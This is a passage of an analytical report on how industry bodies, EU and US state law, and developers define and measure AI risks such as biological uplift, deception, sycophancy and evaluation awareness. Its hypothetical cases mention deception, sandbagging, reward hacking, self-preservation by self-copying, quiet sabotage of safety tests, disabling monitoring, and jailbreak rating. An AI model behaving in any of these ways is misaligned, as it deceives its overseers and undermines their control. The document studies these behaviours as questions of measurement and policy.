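A **relative capability assessment** compares a new model with an earlier one. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model already judged safe to release, the developer can infer that it is safe too. One benchmark for such comparisons is LAB-Bench, which measures performance on practical biology research tasks.

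A **bottleneck assessment** covers a capability that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause severe harm. For example, if novices usually fail because they lack laboratory skills, the evaluator tests whether the model can make up for that. If it can't, the bottleneck remains, even if the model can provide a great deal of information about biology.

A **threat simulation assessment** has participants work through a large part of a simulated attack, with and without the model, and measures how much more often they succeed with the model. It takes more work than the other two assessments but does not depend on experts identifying the right bottleneck. The Forum acknowledges that the line between a bottleneck assessment and a threat simulation is not always clear.

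In the April report, the Forum also uses "evaluation" more narrowly than it did in December. It now defines an evaluation as a structured test of a model's *capabilities* and doesn't mention behaviors. An "assessment" is a set of evaluations plus the analysis of their results. NIST would call the whole assessment an evaluation.

The Forum says in the report that some developers use similar processes to assess a model's "ability to deceive and undermine control in problematic ways". This is also a capability, and the Forum explicitly leaves "determining alignment of models" out of the report's scope.

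Capabilities and propensities should be kept apart because the reasoning behind a relative capability assessment does not carry over to propensities. A model that knows less biology than a safe predecessor is probably no more useful to someone planning an attack. But a model that is worse at deceiving people than its predecessor may still try to deceive them more often. To compare two models' honesty, an evaluator would have to measure how often each one deceives.

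### One laboratory study, labeled

A reader could describe almost all of the following hypothetical study in the Forum's terms for biology. Forty novices attempt a harmless ten-step laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. Half can use a model and a search engine, and the other half have only the search engine.

| Feature of the study | The Forum's term |
|---|---|
| Method | Controlled study |
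| Objective | Uplift |
| Domain | Hazardous biological knowledge |
| Step | Build |
| Type of assessment | Bottleneck if it tests one skill, threat simulation if it covers a core sequence |

Another laboratory could learn a lot from these labels about what the study tested and how. The same briefs would supply little more than a method label for the sales assistant's 2% figure.

But even in biology, evaluators who use the same terms can get different results. In the example, the novices with the model complete six of the ten steps on average, and the others complete four. Two people in each group finish the whole procedure. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points if the evaluator counts steps, and zero if the evaluator counts people who finished. The Forum's description of threat simulation suggests measuring success on the whole sequence, but evaluators would still have to decide how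 serious a mistake must be for an attempt to count as a failure.

### Misalignment as a risk domain and as a security problem

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) covers misalignment in its survey of developers' policies for handling extreme risks. The Forum finds an emerging consensus around three domains: advanced cyber threats; threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and "advanced autonomous behavior threats". It calls the third domain "entirely novel" and says it lacks established assessment frameworks.

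The third domain covers both systems that act against human intentions, perhaps in pursuit of objectives that emerged during training, and systems that rapidly improve themselves, for example by automating AI research. Either can occur without the other. A model could, for instance, be excellent at AI research and do exactly what its developers asked. If a developer reported only that it had tested for "autonomous behavior", readers would not know which of these it had looked for.

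The consensus also doesn't necessarily extend to all three domains. The Forum says that every member's framework includes risks in *two or more* of them, and a framework that covered weapons and cyber attacks but not autonomous behavior would meet that description.

Ordinary deception would probably not qualify for these frameworks. The Forum says they are most useful for risks that meet four conditions: the model adds to the risk from existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could happen quickly or be irreversible. Flattering users about their business plans, for example, is unlikely to cause tens of billions of dollars of damage, which the Forum gives as an example of a catastrophe. The shared vocabulary for extreme risks was not designed to cover flattery, which developers may deal with under other policies.

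The Forum's thresholds follow the same pattern. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. A model that crosses it must then meet a second threshold, which determines whether the developer can safely deploy it or train it further. This works well when the danger comes from a new skill, but less well when it comes from a change in how readily the model uses a skill it already had.

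The Frontier Model Forum returned to misalignment in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which describes "misaligned agent actions" as a chief security challenge. These are consequential actions outside the intended scope of the agent's deployment, whether they result from misaligned instructions, an attacker's input or errors that build up over many steps. The Forum notes that even "AI agent" has no settled definition, and provisionally defines it as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

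This definition is broader than the US agencies' "SI control incident", because it also covers an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction.

The Forum doesn't always use the term so broadly. Later in the brief, it contrasts attacks by malicious actors with "accidental harms to users due to misaligned agent actions", which suggests that misalignment excludes attacks. It is also unclear whether the definition covers deception. A research agent might use only its permitted tools and folders but tell its user that a failed experiment had worked. That would be outside the agent's "intended scope" only if the scope includes honest reporting as well as permitted actions.

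The Forum's list of publications for 2026 also includes a brief on "chain of thought monitorability", researchers' term for how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning.

### Lists that come with a score

Some industry categories come with a working test and a scoring rule. AILuminate is a set of benchmarks from the consortium MLCommons. Its safety benchmark measures how safely a system responds in ordinary conditions, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses that result as a baseline for the system's performance under attack. MLCommons calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". On a simple percentage scale, a system that gives 95% safe replies normally and 80% under attack would have a gap of 15 points. All 39 models MLCommons tested did worse under attack.

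A grade of this kind measures the safety of a system's replies, not a tendency such as deception. An assistant could refuse every harmful request, even under attack, and still tell its users what they want to hear.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, does include a benchmark for a tendency, reward hacking, under "loss of control". Gray Swan describes this as how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Gray Swan reports cheating as a result in its own right, while CAISI treats it mainly as something that makes capability scores unreliable.

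The published description specifies the denominator, which the Forum's briefs do not do for any tendency. But Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so another laboratory could copy the formula but could not check whether it was counting the same acts as cheating.

In November 2026 the Forum also introduced scoring, in a draft framework for rating jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes its aim as a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass a model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors score each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it provides beyond existing tools, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These four scores produce a final rating from low to critical.

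The baseline rises as existing tools improve. A jailbreak that scored two for capability in 2026 might score zero in 2028 because other tools had caught up, even if the jailbreak still worked just as well. Ratings from different years would not be comparable unless each was reported with its baseline.

The draft also departs from the Forum's usual method, because the Forum is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. It may have begun with Anthropic, a Forum member that had published an early draft of its own severity framework, which it was developing with partners. Tom's Hardware found the two documents "strikingly similar", but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version.

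### Whether members use the Forum's terms

In an appendix to the biological taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum applies its own labels to 18 public reports. Six of the reports are model or system cards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

| Card | Methods, as the Forum labels them |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Benchmark, controlled study |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Benchmark |
| Llama 3 | Controlled study |
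| o1 | Benchmark, red teaming |
| GPT-4o | Benchmark, controlled study |
| GPT-4 | Red teaming |

The table is good evidence that the three methods can describe what members were already doing. It is not evidence that members have adopted the terms, because the Forum chose the labels for cards that already existed. The Forum labeled only the methods and did not sort the 18 reports into its four domains or six steps, so the table does not show whether these finer categories are easy to apply.

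Later cards would be a better test, but only for some terms. Developers already used "red teaming" when the Forum defined it, so finding it in a 2026 card would not show that the Forum had any influence. "Bottleneck assessment" and "maximal capability evaluation" are more distinctive. If several members began using them in the Forum's sense after the briefs came out, that would be fairly strong evidence of adoption.

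All six Forum members had published a safety framework by June 2025, and the Forum derived its three risk domains by surveying those frameworks. The Forum's list therefore overlaps with the frameworks partly because it was drawn from them.

### How much weight an industry brief can bear

A brief is useful evidence of how experts at the largest developers describe their work, including details that outsiders might not learn otherwise. It is weaker evidence that each company accepts every definition, and it provides little information about developers outside the Forum, such as xAI or Mistral.

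The briefs have no category for deception rates, but members may still measure them, since the Forum says that some test for the ability to deceive. The category may be missing only because members had no common practice to write down, or because they preferred to begin with weapons and cyber attacks, where governments' concerns were clearer.

The Forum's terms can still spread beyond its members, because it sends comments to government agencies. In one of these, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Forum describes itself as drawing on the expertise of its member firms and on the wider scientific community. If an agency adopted one of the Forum's definitions, companies that had no part in writing it might have to use it.

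Three of the six members are also planning a separate standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA can discipline firms that break its rules. A standards body with similar powers over AI developers would need definitions precise enough to show that a company had broken a rule. The Forum's briefs are voluntary and have never had to provide definitions that precise.

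## How far agreed terms reach into alignment behaviors

A standards body with the power to punish AI developers would have to define what counts as a breach. It could take much of its wording on help with biological weapons from the Forum's briefs, but the openly available texts of SC 42, NIST, the Network and the Forum contain almost no wording on lying to users that it could enforce.

The table applies the four questions to two kinds of misuse and five alignment behaviors. "Measured" means that a body has described or run a test, even if evaluators could count the results differently. "Open" means that the public record does not settle the answer. "Open" is common in SC 42's column because ISO and IEC sell the full standards and several relevant parts are unfinished.

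| | SC 42 | NIST | The Network | The Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Open | Named; draft practices for measuring uplift | Not named in its 2026 guidance | Named and defined; measured in part |
| Cyber misuse | Open | Named | Named; capability measured in a joint test | Named; draft scale for rating jailbreaks |
| Deception | No definition in the free texts | Open | Not named in its 2026 guidance | Named as an ability, not defined |
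| Sycophancy | No definition in the free texts | Open | Not named in its 2026 guidance | No category |
| Self-preservation or resistance to modification | No definition in the free texts | Only a wider term, "SI control incident" | Not named in its 2026 guidance | Only a wider term, "advanced autonomous behavior threats" |
| Sabotage | Open | Only a wider term, "SI control incident" | Not named in its 2026 guidance | Only a wider term, "misaligned agent actions" |
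| Evaluation awareness | Open | Open | Named and described; measured only when the model mentions it | Open |

The fourth question, whether developers use the term, is open in every cell. Developers write about deception and biological risk, but a system card would have to cite one of these bodies or repeat its definition to show that the developer took the term from it. The Forum's labels for 18 public reports don't settle the question even for biology, because the Forum applied them itself.

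Evaluation awareness is the only one of the five behaviors for which any of the four gives practical instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes them in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Evaluators can have a language model scan the transcripts for signs that the tested model recognized the test, then check a sample of its labels against human judgments. The Network had a practical reason to include this, since a model that behaves differently under test makes other scores less reliable. Sycophancy affects other scores less. A model that flatters its users can still get an accurate score on a chemistry benchmark, so someone writing guidance on capability tests could easily leave sycophancy out.

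The wider terms in the rows on self-preservation and sabotage cover very different acts. One agent might copy itself to another server to avoid being replaced, while another might quietly weaken a safety test that its operator asked it to write. Both acts could be control incidents under the US agencies' terms and misaligned actions under the Forum's. If a company reported 12 such events, readers would not know how many involved an agent trying to preserve itself.

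NIST's coverage may grow over time. When it released the draft on benchmarks, NIST said that CAISI expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, but it did not say which.

### The EU's list of propensities

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a much fuller list. The code is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced ones, whose effects could spread widely. An appendix lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of that risk, and signatories must consider them when identifying a model's risks.

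| Propensity in the Code | Does the Code explain it? |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | No |
| Misalignment with human values | One example, disregard for fundamental rights |
| Tendency to use capabilities harmfully | Two examples, manipulating and deceiving; the glossary defines deception |
| Tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure sources | No |
| Discriminatory bias | No |
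| Lack of performance reliability | No |
| Lawlessness | Yes, in the list itself |
| "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | No |
| "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | No |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | No |

Sycophancy is not on the list. Sabotage by a model appears elsewhere in the chapter, among the insider threats that a developer's security measures should address.

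Lawlessness means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. Lawyers already debate what a financial adviser owes a client, for example, so an evaluator could ask whether a model's financial advice would have met those duties. The answer would vary by country.

The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This includes evading oversight, for example when a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

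The two invented laboratories would each agree with parts of this definition and object to others. Like Laboratory B, it counts omissions as deception, since leaving out a fact can produce a false belief as effectively as a lie. But it lacks Laboratory A's requirement that the model know its statement is false. A model that had learned an outdated tax rate and repeated it to every user would systematically produce false beliefs, so the definition, read literally, would make that model deceptive. Most people would call that an error, and the Code has a separate entry for misinformation.

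The word "systematically" is also hard to apply. Laboratory B found 80 misleading transcripts in 1,000. Most evaluators would probably call the behavior systematic if the model hid the same bank charge in all 80, but some would not if the transcripts had nothing in common. The Commission tells signatories to interpret the terms in light of the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That might help an evaluator exclude harmless mistakes, but it does not provide a counting rule.

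Another difficulty is that the Commission's definition of "model elicitation" covers work to "systematically enhance" a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, so that evaluators can measure the full range that someone could plausibly bring out. For a propensity, this gives something like a worst case. An evaluator who pushed an AI sales assistant toward lying might report a deception rate of 40%, while ordinary customers encountered a rate of 2%. The Commission also asks evaluators to match the model's expected use, which would give a rate closer to 2%. A report would need to give both rates and explain how each was measured.

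### What a developer has to do with the list

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking as possible causes of loss of control. Signatories must therefore consider these propensities, but mainly as possible causes of a larger disaster, so their assessments might never cover an assistant that misled customers about fees.

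For each identified risk, developers usually have to set tiers that help them decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must define these tiers in terms of capabilities, but including propensities is optional. A developer could therefore satisfy this part of the Code without deciding how much deception is acceptable.

The Code makes a similar distinction when a developer wants to show that a new model is as safe as an older one. On capabilities, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that add no material risk. On propensities, there must be no known difference that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. The capability condition requires measurement, but a developer that had never measured either model's deception rate might still meet the propensity condition because it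 knew of no difference.

Developers do have to give the EU's AI Office details that would expose many differences in definition. Their reports must explain how they scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Five would not be enough to check a deception rate. If 8% of transcripts are deceptive, the chance that five random ones include none is

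$$0.92^5 \approx 0.66$$

or about two in three. The AI Office may ask for more samples, and with a few hundred transcripts it could recount the results under a rule of its own. The public gets only a summarized version of these reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A definition from SC 42 could eventually help here, because the signatories recognize that they may be able to rely on international standards that cover the chapter's provisions. The Network has already taken some terms from the Code, and a footnote in its guidance refers readers to the Code's requirements for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

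### "Deceptive techniques" in California law

A clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, can make a model's deception a reportable event, although California has no list of propensities. The law applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

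Under the law, one type of critical safety incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This counts only if the model does it outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law does not define "deceptive techniques".

The conditions exclude a good deal, as some invented cases show.

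| What the model does | Is it reportable under this clause? |
|---|---|
| Lies to a customer about a fee | No, because it did not deceive its developer |
| Hides a forbidden action from its developer's monitoring, in a test of whether it would | No, because the test was designed to elicit this |
| Hides the same action during a programming benchmark | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
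| Hides the same action while doing ordinary work for the developer | Yes, on the same condition |

The law does not define "evaluation" either, and the dispute over that word could affect what a developer has to report. Suppose a developer runs 50 sets of tasks on a new model over two weeks, and one set is designed to elicit deception. The model disables its monitoring during a different set, on mathematics. In the Network's usage, each set is a separate evaluation, so the incident happened outside the deception evaluation. In NIST's usage, the two weeks of testing could be a single evaluation, and the developer might argue that the exemption covers all of it. A regulator would probably reject that argument because the mathematics tasks were not designed to elicit such behavior, but the law's wording does not rule it out.

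The deception clause covers the only one of the four types of critical safety incident that does not require death, injury or some other harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill from shortly before it passed, reports that amendments had narrowed certain types to cases that actually result in harm. The clause on deceptive techniques still had no such requirement, presumably because legislators saw this kind of deception as a warning that worse incidents could follow.

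SB 53 makes one other, less direct reference to deception, in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, including "theft by false pretense". Legislators could rely on criminal law to define that offence, but they had no comparable body of law for a model that misleads its own developer.

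SB 53 also gives developers' wording some legal weight. A developer may use its system card as the transparency report the law requires, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer wrote in its card that a model "showed no deception against our monitoring", a regulator could ask what it had counted as deception. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer accused of using too narrow a definition could point out that the law does not provide one.

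Large developers must also describe their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus practices into their safety frameworks. This requirement could bring definitions from SC 42, NIST or the Forum into use. But the committee stresses in its analysis that the bill does not prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, so a developer can describe its approach without adopting anyone's definition of deception.

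Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, a state department must recommend each year whether to update certain definitions to reflect scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The committee's analysis lists three terms under review: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Deceptive techniques" is not among them, so its definition will probably not change.

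Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. If the report gives only a total, they won't know whether any incidents involved deception.

### Audit laws that need terms but do not supply them

In 2026, Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, and added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions as closely tracking those in California and New York, so the Illinois law probably leaves deception undefined too.

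The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that the audit be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditing standards generally deal with matters such as evidence and independence, and they do not define sycophancy.

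Lawyers describe the scope of these audits differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring auditors to check compliance with the section on developers' safety frameworks. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations, along with an assessment of internal controls. Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine a model's risks and mitigations. Under the quoted wording, which is the narrowest, auditors would check developers mainly against their own promises.

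For example, a developer might promise in its framework to keep its model's deception rate below 5%. If the framework specified what to count, the auditor could check whether the developer had applied its rule correctly. If it didn't, the auditor would have to choose a rule or accept the developer's choice. The two invented laboratories' rules would then lead to opposite verdicts.

California took a voluntary approach. In September 2026 the governor signed two bills, one on organizations that verify AI systems and one that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The text of the first, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines "AI auditor", "covered AI audit" and "independent verification organization", but doesn't define any model behavior.

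Under SB 813, auditors will have to supply the terms, since an applicant for state designation must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. By January 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for judging applicants, taking into account existing standards and practices from government agencies, standards organizations, auditors and AI companies. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could discuss what counts as deception, but the law does not require them to.

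Each designated organization must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarizing its standards and methodologies. If the summaries are detailed enough, readers could compare how auditors define the same behavior. But the organizations may redact trade secrets, which might include scoring rubrics.

No company has to hire one of these organizations, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary. *SB 813*, an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes them as "super-auditors" who can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal compliance. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard would be relevant but not conclusive evidence. If the harm came from a misleading answer, the two sides might well argue over whether the audit had counted omissions.

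Illinois and California both create demand for shared terms. Illinois requires audits but does not specify the measurements, while California asks auditors to specify their measurements but does not require anyone to use them. To be ready for 2028, auditors will need working definitions even if SC 42 has not finished its standards on red teaming and text-based systems by then.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

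Developers were already using terms for alignment behaviors before most of these rules and guidelines existed. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house alignment tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its own models so the safeguards would not interfere with the tests.

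The main categories had little in common.

| Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Instruction hierarchy (whose instructions a model follows when they conflict) |
| Self-preservation | Jailbreaking |
| Whistleblowing | Hallucination |
| Support for human misuse | Scheming |
| Ability to undermine safety tests and oversight | |

Some of the categories overlap in substance. OpenAI's tests of scheming looked for deceptive behavior, and a model might well deceive someone to preserve itself. But a reader could not look up a self-preservation heading in OpenAI's report and compare the result with Anthropic's.

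Anthropic found at least some sycophancy in every Anthropic and OpenAI model it studied except o3. In some of OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers.

It is hard to tell from this which models were more truthful, as another invented example shows. Two models receive the same 100 questions. One declines 70, answers 30 and gets 12 wrong. The other declines 10, answers 90 and gets 36 wrong.

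| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 36% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 40% | 40% |

The bold model hallucinates three times as often by the first measure, but by the second, the two models are equally unreliable when they answer. Both measures are reasonable, and a developer could call either one the "hallucination rate".

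The companies cautioned against treating their results as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models much better than the other's and they did not have the same access. They also looked for troubling behavior that models might attempt in artificial situations, so the results don't show how often it would happen in real use. All the models are now old, so the exercise is better evidence about vocabulary than about current systems.

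NIST's draft on benchmarks and the Network's guidance did not exist yet, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't have taken their terms from either. Both companies are members of the Forum and had its general taxonomy of December 2024, but that taxonomy had no category for sycophancy or self-preservation. The exercise shows that at least two members had tests for behaviors the Forum had not classified, so the Forum would have had some common practice to describe if it had revised its taxonomy.

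### Why dangerous capabilities were easier to name

The clearest advantage of the capability terms is that they refer to a harm outside the model, so people who disagree about how a model works can still agree on whether the harm has happened. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

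Sycophancy has no such outside event. A model that praises a nervous beginner's first song too warmly may do no harm, but the same exaggerated praise for a business plan could cost someone their savings. An evaluator who counted only harmful flattery would have to predict what each user would do next, while counting all flattery would include many cases that nobody minds.

Capability terms could also draw on established fields. Three of the Forum's six steps toward a biological threat (design, acquisition and release) also appear in the European Commission's description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A biosecurity specialist could probably match most of the other steps fairly easily.

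Psychologists and lawyers have long studied deception, but much of their vocabulary applies to a person with beliefs and intentions. A court can ask what a seller knew about a car, but an evaluator has to decide what "knowing" means for a model before asking what it knew. The Commission avoids this problem by leaving knowledge out of its definition of deception, so the definition can include honest errors.

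The third advantage is that rules and company policies tie decisions to capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the European tiers must also refer to capabilities. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer has to define what it is measuring, at least for its own purposes. Developers face no similar pressure to define sycophancy.

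This third explanation is weaker than the other two because the causation may be reversed. Legislators and companies may have set thresholds for capabilities partly because they already had usable terms for them. In that case, a threshold for deception might not produce a good definition, and developers might just favor whichever one made compliance easiest.

### Capability terms are disputed too

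A good objection to this comparison is that people also disagree about capabilities. A score for cybersecurity or uplift can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark or on what evaluators count as success. Even the line between good and bad capabilities is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum concedes in its general taxonomy that the ability to detect cyber vulnerabilities can be both desirable and dangerous, since defenders need it as much as attackers do. California's legislators removed the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" from SB 53 and folded it into the definition of catastrophic risk.

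The objection is right about measurement, since agreed names for capabilities have not produced comparable scores.

But the disputes are often of different kinds. In the Network's third joint test, a model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks differed because one was harder, but evaluators could still agree on whether the model had solved a given task. In the first joint test, the institutes removed most of the gap between their mathematics scores by correcting their software. When the two laboratories disagree about a misleading omission, they have no software to fix, because they are reading the same transcript and disagree about whether the omission should be counted at all.

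The second joint test offers some support for this, since human annotators and a judge model sometimes disagreed even when they had written criteria. But the evidence is indirect, because the replies they scored were about privacy, crime and other misuse rather than deception.

Some terms also don't fit the divide between capabilities and tendencies. Discriminatory bias is a tendency, yet SC 42 has a definition of bias, and civil rights groups could give NIST something close to a working test because they had decades of discrimination law to draw on. Persuasion is a capability, and the European Commission lists "capabilities to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" alongside those for cyber attacks and weapons. But to measure a model's ability to manipulate people, an evaluator must first separate manipulation from honest persuasion, which is about as hard as deciding whether an omission is deceptive.

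Whether evaluators can independently check each case matters more than whether a term describes a capability or a tendency. They can check whether a cybersecurity task was solved and, to some extent, whether two otherwise identical home buyers were treated unequally. To check for flattery, they would first have to agree on how much praise a piece of work deserved.

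## Why agreement has been slow

Evaluators have trouble agreeing on how much praise is too much, and they haven't settled on a meaning for "evaluation" either, which should be easier. This section asks why shared terms of every kind take years, and why terms for behaviors such as deception lag behind terms for dangerous capabilities. Possible causes include formal procedure, unsettled concepts, differences in purpose, changes in government mandates and companies' incentives. Each would have different effects, so the record can partly distinguish between them.

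### Slow procedures

A voted standard takes years, while the Network and the Forum can publish within months.

| Document | Start | Point reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, verification and validation analysis (42119-3) | November 2022 | Final draft stage, February 2026 | 39 months |
| SC 42, generative AI amendment to the vocabulary | October 2023 | Projected European publication, March 2027 | About 41 months |
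| NIST, zero draft on TEVV | March 2025 | Still an outline, July 2026 | 17 months |
| NIST, zero draft on documentation | March 2025 | First full public draft, July 2026 | 16 months |
| The Network, consensus areas | Meeting in December 2025 | Publication, February 2026 | 2 months |
| The Network, *Best Practice* | Meeting in December 2025 | Publication, July 2026 | 7 months |
| The Forum, general taxonomy | First brief on evaluations, July 2024 | Publication, December 2024 | 5 months |

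The starting points are only roughly comparable. For NIST's two drafts, the starting point is the date it created the project's web page, and the Forum may have begun its taxonomy before July 2024. The Network's two documents took 15 and 20 months, counted from its founding in November 2024. Both still took less time than SC 42's.

NIST started the zero drafts because the people it consulted kept asking for AI standards to be written quickly and with contributions from many kinds of experts who don't usually take part. NIST considers these two goals especially hard to meet together, since each new group brings its own vocabulary and objections. But the TEVV text still wasn't a full draft after 17 months, and nobody had voted on it in that time, so voting can't be the only source of delay.

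If procedure were the main cause, the faster bodies would define a term first and SC 42 would follow. "Red teaming" roughly fits this pattern. The Forum had a definition by December 2024 and the Network by July 2026, while SC 42's guidance on the subject was still at an early stage in June 2026. But the two definitions differ, so speed did not produce agreement.

Agreement on deception has been slow even though neither the Forum nor the Network needs a formal ballot to publish a definition. The Forum wrote its general taxonomy in about five months, but in the following 21 months it did not add a category for how often a model deceives. The Network's guidance does not mention deception.

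However, the Network may have published quickly because its document covers only easy questions. It needed two months to record that evaluators should state their purpose and check their transcripts, which few people would dispute. It might have needed much longer to agree on whether misleading omissions count as deception. The dates therefore show that procedure delays SC 42, but not how long an informal body would need to agree on a difficult term.

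### Concepts that experts still dispute

The best evidence on how well researchers define what they measure is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, which left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked those by hand, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

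| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Treat it as a composite of several parts | 61.2% |
| Present evidence that the test measures what it claims to | 53.4% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. If that percentage applies only to benchmarks with a definition, as the results section has it, the share of all 445 with a widely accepted definition is

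$$0.782 \times 0.522 \approx 0.41$$

or about two in five. Elsewhere in the paper, Bean and colleagues apply the 47.8% to all the benchmarks, so this figure is approximate.

Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1% of the total, or about 36. Bean and colleagues single them out as often targeting contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". This supports the view that alignment terms are less mature than most, though "often" is too vague to show by how much.

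The scoring methods also suit capabilities better than behavior. Of the 445 benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part. This method compares the model's answer with a fixed correct one, so it works for arithmetic but not for deception. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human ratings.

The reviewers didn't always agree with each other either. Two of them independently assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger scale, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a question with *k* possible answers on which reviewers match a proportion *p* of the time, the formula is

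$$\kappa = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.524 would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages therefore give a useful rough picture of the field, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

The review also covers no articles published after 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Many of the tests in system cards are such benchmarks, and they could be better or worse than the academic ones.

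#### Evaluation as social science

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain the contested definitions by arguing that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have faced for over fifty years with concepts such as democracy and media bias. They use the same political science framework as Chouldechova and colleagues, in which researchers narrow a loose concept to an explicit definition before writing instructions for scorers. They think AI researchers often go straight from the loose concept to a test.

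Two well-known benchmarks for stereotyping start with a general definition of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to apply it. One worker might count a true generalization about a group as a stereotype, while another might not. The resulting score mixes the two views, and nobody can tell from it which was more common.

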